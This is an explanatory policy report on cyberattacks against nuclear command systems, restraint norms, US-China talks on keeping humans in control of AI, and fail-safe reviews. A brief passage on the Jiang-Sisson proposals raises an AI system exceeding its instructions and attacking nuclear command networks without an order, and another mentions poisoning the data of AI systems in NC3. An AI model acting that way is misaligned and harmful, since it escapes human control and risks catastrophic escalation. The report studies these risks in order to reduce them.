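This is a strong objection to any pledge that a state would rely on for its safety, but a restraint norm requires less trust than a disarmament treaty. A country that scraps missiles is weaker if its rival cheats, whereas a country that stops hacking its rival's NC3 can still defend its own networks. It does lose intelligence and a wartime option, but it does not become easier to hack. A government could also enforce part of the norm at home, for example by requiring the president's approval for any operation that might touch another country's NC3. That would at least reduce the risk of an intrusion that no leader intended.

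### Systems that serve both kinds of war

Even honest governments would struggle to agree on what the pledge covered, because many satellites, networks and command centres are dual-use. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a member of NTI's study group, has analysed this problem, which he calls "entanglement". He worries that a conventional war could become nuclear without either side planning it.

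Armies have long attacked enemy communications early in a conventional war, and the attacker may want only to blind a fleet or ground an air force. Lindsay adds that a victim whose nuclear forces use the same links might not only mistake the attack for a nuclear one but also fear losing the use of its nuclear weapons or its chance to destroy the enemy's first.

A pledge that protected all dual-use systems would put many valuable conventional targets off limits. A government could also add a minor nuclear function to a conventional network to protect it. But a pledge that covered only purely nuclear systems would leave out many of the satellites most likely to cause a misunderstanding if hacked.

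As an alternative, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that countries could agree to separate their nuclear systems from their conventional ones, and could warn that any attack on a nuclear system would have serious consequences. An attacker could then hit conventional communications without seeming to threaten the nuclear deterrent, and could not excuse an attack on nuclear systems by claiming that the target was conventional.

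Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would be expensive. Governments often combine them to save money and have fewer systems, so separation would mean paying for duplicate satellites and networks. Some may also combine them in the hope that an enemy will hesitate to attack a satellite with a nuclear role, and separation would remove that protection from their conventional forces. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that it would take a sustained effort to make sure no unintended connections remained. A rival would have trouble confirming this from outside, so separation would make the pledge clearer but not much easier to verify. The Pentagon also plans to share parts of its new conventional command network with NC3, which would connect the systems more closely.

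### Would a norm help to identify the culprit?

In response to the problem of verification, NTI's Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that if states had agreed on a norm against cyberattacks on nuclear systems, a country that suffered one could more readily assume that a non-state group was responsible. It might then avoid retaliating against another government.

How much a norm would help depends on who was hacking before it. Suppose states cause nine intrusions for every one by anyone else, and a norm cuts state intrusions by 90%. There would then be 0.9 state intrusions for every one by anyone else, so states would still be behind 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%, of those that remain. That is down from 90%, but a leader who assumed a non-state group was responsible would be wrong almost half the time. To make that assumption right nine times out of ten, the norm would have to prevent nearly 99% of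 state intrusions.

The starting ratio may also favor NTI's assumption too much. Lindsay thinks non-state groups are unlikely to have much ability to attack NC3, and other nuclear powers are the most likely intruders. If states began with 99 intrusions for every one by others, the same 90% cut would still leave them responsible for about 91% of intrusions. AI tools that help smaller groups hack could move the ratio the other way, which would make NTI's assumption more likely to hold without making the nuclear systems safer.

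The average rate of compliance would be a poor guide to whether a state will keep the norm in a crisis, because a state has the most to gain from breaking it then. A government planning a real attack would also want its victim to blame criminals or terrorists. A leader could reasonably treat the norm as a reason to investigate and contact the other government before acting, but it would be poor evidence that that government was innocent.

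The same example suggests a better argument for the norm. Total intrusions fall from ten to 1.9, so leaders would have to work out who was responsible about a fifth as often. This would help even if no one could identify the culprit correctly, but only if most states kept their word most of the time.

### What governments have promised

Russia was NTI's first choice for talks, but relations have since deteriorated. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The main reasons included the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that AI may now offer more room for nuclear agreements than traditional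 arms control.

The United States and China have made the most visible progress. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons does not rule out hacking another country's command systems. An officer could order a hack of that country's early warning satellites without handing any decision to a machine. If the hack caused a false warning, the country's president would still be in control but might order a launch because of it. Saltini and Pan add that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control either.

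They propose that countries agree to keep the chance of an accidental launch below a fixed limit, such as one in ten million per year. Engineers would estimate the chance that each safeguard fails, as they do for nuclear power stations. Suppose an AI system produces false warning data once every ten years. If backup systems, human operators and the president each fail to catch the error 1% of the time, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01³, or one in ten million. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An intruder who planted false data just as often, and could defeat the backup systems and deceive the operators, would raise the yearly risk to one in a thousand. A safety limit would therefore need to account for deliberate attacks, whose likelihood is much harder to estimate than that of a mechanical fault.

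Talks on AI have become more frequent since then. Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September, when Xi visited the White House, the US government announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", its term for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government said in its account that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation.

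Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work.

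None of these publicly announced commitments limits cyber operations against NC3. The incident channel comes closest to helping, because one government could use it to tell the other that an AI system had entered a network by accident. It is less clear that either would use it to discuss a hack by human spies, which the government responsible would normally deny.

### What experts from both countries propose

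American and Chinese specialists have worked on the cyber problem more directly. The Carnegie Endowment and its partners published *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a joint study meant to give both countries a shared body of unclassified knowledge about cyber threats to NC3. Jiang writes that the US and China did not incorporate the points from this dialogue into their policies.

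Five years later, Jiang proposed that Washington and Beijing explore a commitment not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3, including by poisoning their data. He also wants them to work out how to identify and spare dual-use parts of the network whose loss could cause a misunderstanding. This is the recent proposal closest to NTI's norm. It is narrower because it focuses on AI systems and does not clearly rule out spying, but it covers attacks ordered by people. Jiang acknowledges that his proposals fall well short of verifiable assurances.

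In September 2026, Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3. Jiang called for a ban on autonomous AI attacks against nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

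These rules address the serious new danger that an AI system could malfunction or exceed its instructions and attack NC3 without an order. The victim might have only minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate. But under either rule, a general could still order an attack on NC3. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Beijing may take days to agree on a response. That delay might be tolerable if technicians found spying software in peacetime, but a hotline that slow would be useless to a president with a few minutes to judge a missile warning.

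NTI has also kept talking to Chinese experts. According to *NTI Advances Dialogue on U.S.-China Nuclear Risk Reduction*, NTI held a private roundtable for 25 experts and officials on 2 April 2026, where Jiang spoke about the obstacles to talks on nuclear weapons and AI. Participants discussed how competition over AI could deepen mistrust, and stressed that both governments would need direction from their presidents. Earlier that year, NTI and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which had also taken part in the Carnegie study, had begun a two-year project on strategic competition.

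NTI's public account of the roundtable does not mention a pledge against hacking NC3. It gives more attention to fail-safe reviews, in which each country examines its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* emphasises that these reviews need no negotiation or agreement between states.

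## What do fail-safe reviews do, and have they worked?

In a fail-safe review, a nuclear-armed state checks its own weapons and command systems for weaknesses and looks for better safeguards. The term "fail-safe" is old, and *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a brief for the European Leadership Network (ELN), cites a 1958 US Air Force memorandum on sending bombers towards their targets after a warning. The crews would attack only if they received a further order, so they would not drop their bombs if the radio failed.

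### Three safeguards and a gap

NTI gives three examples of fail-safe measures. A permissive action link is a coded device that prevents a weapon from firing until someone activates it. An arm/safe switch is a physical switch that prevents detonation even if other safety steps fail. The two-person rule prevents anyone from launching or detonating a weapon alone.

Measures such as launch codes and the two-person rule protect against thieves, accidents and rogue officers. They do much less against a false warning, the scenario NTI described most firmly in 2018. If a president believed the warning and ordered a launch, the crews would receive valid codes and two people would carry out the order as required, so these measures wouldn't stop it.

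In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024), who worked on defence policy at the White House in the 1990s, suggests other measures to deal with that danger: a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, limits on the president's sole authority to order their use, and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. These measures are harder to adopt than a lock or a switch because they restrict the president's options or could interfere with a deliberate launch.

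### The Kirkpatrick committee

The first American review began in 1990, after Sam Nunn, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, pressed for it. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead an independent committee. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), Cheney asked whether the command system could meet both of the always/never requirements. The committee heard briefings from outside experts, used "red teams" to play attackers, and considered dissenting views.

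The review produced more than 50 steps, according to Andreasen, but most remain secret. The public parts of the report recommend stricter standards for the people who handle nuclear weapons, crisis communications among several countries, and work with Russia on missile launch warnings. A paragraph on China is entirely classified.

The best-documented result is a set of coded locks on the weapons of ballistic missile submarines. NTI found plans for them in two Pentagon documents from 1994 and 1995, and secondary sources suggest that the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997. The locks stop a crew from launching on its own, provided that the crew does not already hold the code.

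The committee also studied devices to destroy missiles and bombs after launch, but little is public about what it recommended or whether the Pentagon acted. These devices have their own always/never problem, because an enemy who obtained the destruct signal could use it against missiles the president had meant to fire.

At least one public statement indicates that the Pentagon clarified its procedures for Emergency Action Messages, the orders sent to launch crews. It is unclear whether the committee prompted other measures. A November 1991 Pentagon paper mentions at least four of the committee's ideas for reducing risk, but the committee was still working then, and NTI cannot tell who influenced whom.

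The locks show that a review can lead to lasting change, although nobody can say whether they have ever prevented a launch. They addressed unauthorised use, not false warnings. The political conditions were unusually good. The committee believed that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and President George H. W. Bush had already announced nuclear initiatives. Even so, carrying out the recommendations took several years and two administrations.

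### The second American review

In March 2020, in remarks on the fiftieth anniversary of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Nunn proposed that all nuclear-armed states conduct new reviews. He and Ernest Moniz repeated the proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2020 and April 2023. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* traces the idea to the Kirkpatrick report and to NTI's 2018 and 2020 studies.

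NTI also lobbied Congress, which ordered an independent American review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The law required the Pentagon to conduct it in a similar way to Kirkpatrick's. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, said the independent review would cover the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack.

NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* sets out four conditions for doing this well:

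- The reviewers should be independent, with varied expertise and significant input from scientists and private companies.
- They should be free to recommend technical, procedural and policy changes, including steps to take with other countries.
- The president should direct the review and make clear that its recommendations must be bold and practical.
- Congress should contribute to the review, oversee it and support its main results.

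Former officials and experts with no day-to-day role in running nuclear forces carried out the review. At a February 2025 workshop in New Delhi, American participants said the review covered personnel, the weapons laboratories, command systems and the supply chain for components. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), they also said it was "independent of any past, current, or future nuclear doctrine or posture".

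That makes the review useful to any president, but may also have excluded the most important question. Giving leaders more time to decide, as NTI proposed in 2018, depends partly on alert levels and launch on warning, which are matters of posture. Reviewers limited to technical questions could find a flaw in a warning computer without considering whether the country should be ready to fire missiles within minutes of that computer's alarm. However, the official scope is classified, so the reviewers may have gone further than this description suggests.

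The review ended in 2024, and the Biden administration declassified none of it. The administration reasoned that if Washington published findings, other governments might feel they had to do the same and decide not to hold reviews. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports this reasoning but calls the continued secrecy "a missed opportunity" to promote reviews abroad. The paper discloses that the reviewers examined threats from AI but does not give their conclusions.

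NTI says that Congress received a briefing on the review, but in October 2025 Berghofer assumed that it had not yet received one. He also noted that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review. That same month, NTI and its partners planned to press the US government to implement the findings, which suggests that they thought work remained. Because the government's follow-up is also classified, the public cannot tell whether this review has produced anything comparable to the submarine locks.

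### Taking the idea abroad

In February 2023 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), whose leaders include Nunn, Moniz and the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov, called on every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems. From 2024 NTI helped the ELN and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network hold workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, is not on that list, and neither are North Korea and Israel. In February 2026, 75 senior figures from around the world signed another appeal.

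British officials were the most direct in rejecting the American model. NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) reports that they opposed an independent review of that kind. Britain has only one nuclear weapon system, which an in-house group checks continuously, and the United States reviews the safeguards every year under a 1958 agreement. The officials accepted that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers" but feared this would duplicate existing work.

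French officials also saw no immediate need for an independent review. They rely on the *contrôle gouvernemental*, a set of legal rules that separates the people who operate the weapons from those who check their security. A special unit of the gendarmerie carries out some of the checks and does not answer to the chief of staff. NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) says France updated the rules in February 2024 because of growing threats to critical information systems and tightened its control of subcontractors in April 2025.

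If these systems are good, the British and French cases weaken the claim that every country needs a special review like America's. They also show how hard it is for outsiders to compare safeguards, because the officials who vouch for them cannot publish the results.

Indian participants generally accepted the value of independent reviews but argued that their own forces carried less day-to-day risk. India has a no-first-use policy, keeps its forces on low alert and stores warheads apart from their delivery systems. Pakistani participants pointed to existing internal scrutiny. Their second workshop, in May 2026, included current officials. According to the summary, only a few people in Pakistan can see the risks across the whole nuclear system.

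The first difficulty in China was translation, because "fail-safe" has no easy Chinese equivalent. Participants at an October 2024 workshop in Beijing discussed several options, including one that means managing the consequences of a nuclear accident, which is a different task from preventing a mistaken launch. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), participants preferred a short definition in military language, which political and military leaders would understand more easily.

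The group met again in Beijing in October 2025. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) says the participants agreed that a review would need a commitment from the country's leaders to hold it and to carry out its recommendations. The American delegation, which included the former US Strategic Command chief Admiral James Ellis, also met the Chinese foreign ministry, according to *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing*.

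These efforts have produced interest but not commitments. According to Berghofer, the United States is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states known to have held comprehensive fail-safe reviews, and the workshop summaries mention no promise by another government to hold one.

The campaign also aimed at the 2026 NPT review conference, where the treaty's members assess how well it is working. The Beijing participants hoped the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises would issue a joint statement beforehand, but were willing to accept a later date. Berghofer urged France and Britain to submit papers describing their safeguards. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, had already recommended regular reviews in a May 2025 working paper.

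### What a review would have to examine now

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of NTI called for new "AI-informed" reviews. She argues that three assumptions behind earlier safety checks may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it.

Testing is difficult partly because an AI model that interprets sensor data can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could try. A safety switch has so few positions that engineers can try each of them under heat and shock. Suppose a government wants 95% confidence that a warning model gives a false alarm in fewer than one in a million harmless events. It would need about three million independent tests without a false alarm, because a model with an error rate of exactly one in a million would pass *n* tests with probability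 (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about three million.

Computers could run that many simulations, but the results would apply only to events like the simulated ones. If the supplier changed the model, the old results might no longer apply.

Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is used, including in intelligence agencies and conventional forces whose work reaches the president. Then they would need to test people and software together, for example by giving officers a confident but wrong AI assessment during an exercise and seeing whether anyone challenged it. The two-person rule would be a weaker safeguard if both people relied on the same false summary.

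The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds invented outputs and exploitable software flaws to the list of hazards. Participants in the May 2026 Pakistan dialogue wanted reviewers to study how such failures might combine in a crisis. A false news story might seem harmless by itself but could make an ambiguous radar signal more convincing.

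A review every thirty years would be far too slow to keep up with new AI models. The same participants suggested smaller "modular" reviews of one technology or programme between the comprehensive ones, and said that the US government might start by updating the AI part of its 2024 review. That is sensible, provided that the reviewers also check how the updated part affects everything connected to it.

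### Does it help that nobody has to negotiate?

A government benefits from preventing its own mistaken launch even if its rivals don't do the same. It can therefore start a review without the trust or verification that a restraint norm would need, which is an advantage when arms control talks have stalled.

A country can conduct a fail-safe review alone, but it may need a partner to carry out some of the recommendations. The Kirkpatrick committee and the Beijing workshops, for example, both discussed sharing data on missile launches, which requires a partner. NTI's 2018 report warned that unilateral improvements can sometimes add to instability. If a country strengthened its command network to survive a nuclear attack, its leaders would feel less pressure to launch early, but a rival might conclude that it was preparing to fight a nuclear war. NTI says that reviews should also consider joint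 steps and that they do not replace arms control.

Secrecy also limits the value of reviews as what NTI calls a "unilateral confidence-building measure", because a rival can gain little confidence from findings it never sees. Berghofer replies that governments can explain how they check their weapons without revealing what they found, as France does in its defence code. This would show that a process exists, but not that it works. French members of parliament can at least question those in charge, whereas British ministers cannot discuss the review arrangements even in Parliament. NTI also hopes that states which separately discover similar weaknesses will want to talk about them.

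Each state would also be judging itself. To limit this conflict of interest, the workshop participants endorsed a rule against "double-hatting", meaning that people with current operational jobs in the nuclear force could not serve as reviewers. They also wanted staff to be able to report weaknesses without punishment. Even so, the reviewers would probably be retired officers and weapons scientists, who understand the system but may share the assumptions of those who run it. Britain's annual check by the United States is more independent, but it depends on an unusually close alliance.

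Finally, a review can find weak points and recommend changes that make an intrusion less likely to cause a launch, but it cannot stop an adversary from breaking in, and new flaws will appear after it ends. Reviewers who found foreign software inside the network would face the cybersecurity dilemma, though in peacetime they would at least have weeks to investigate.
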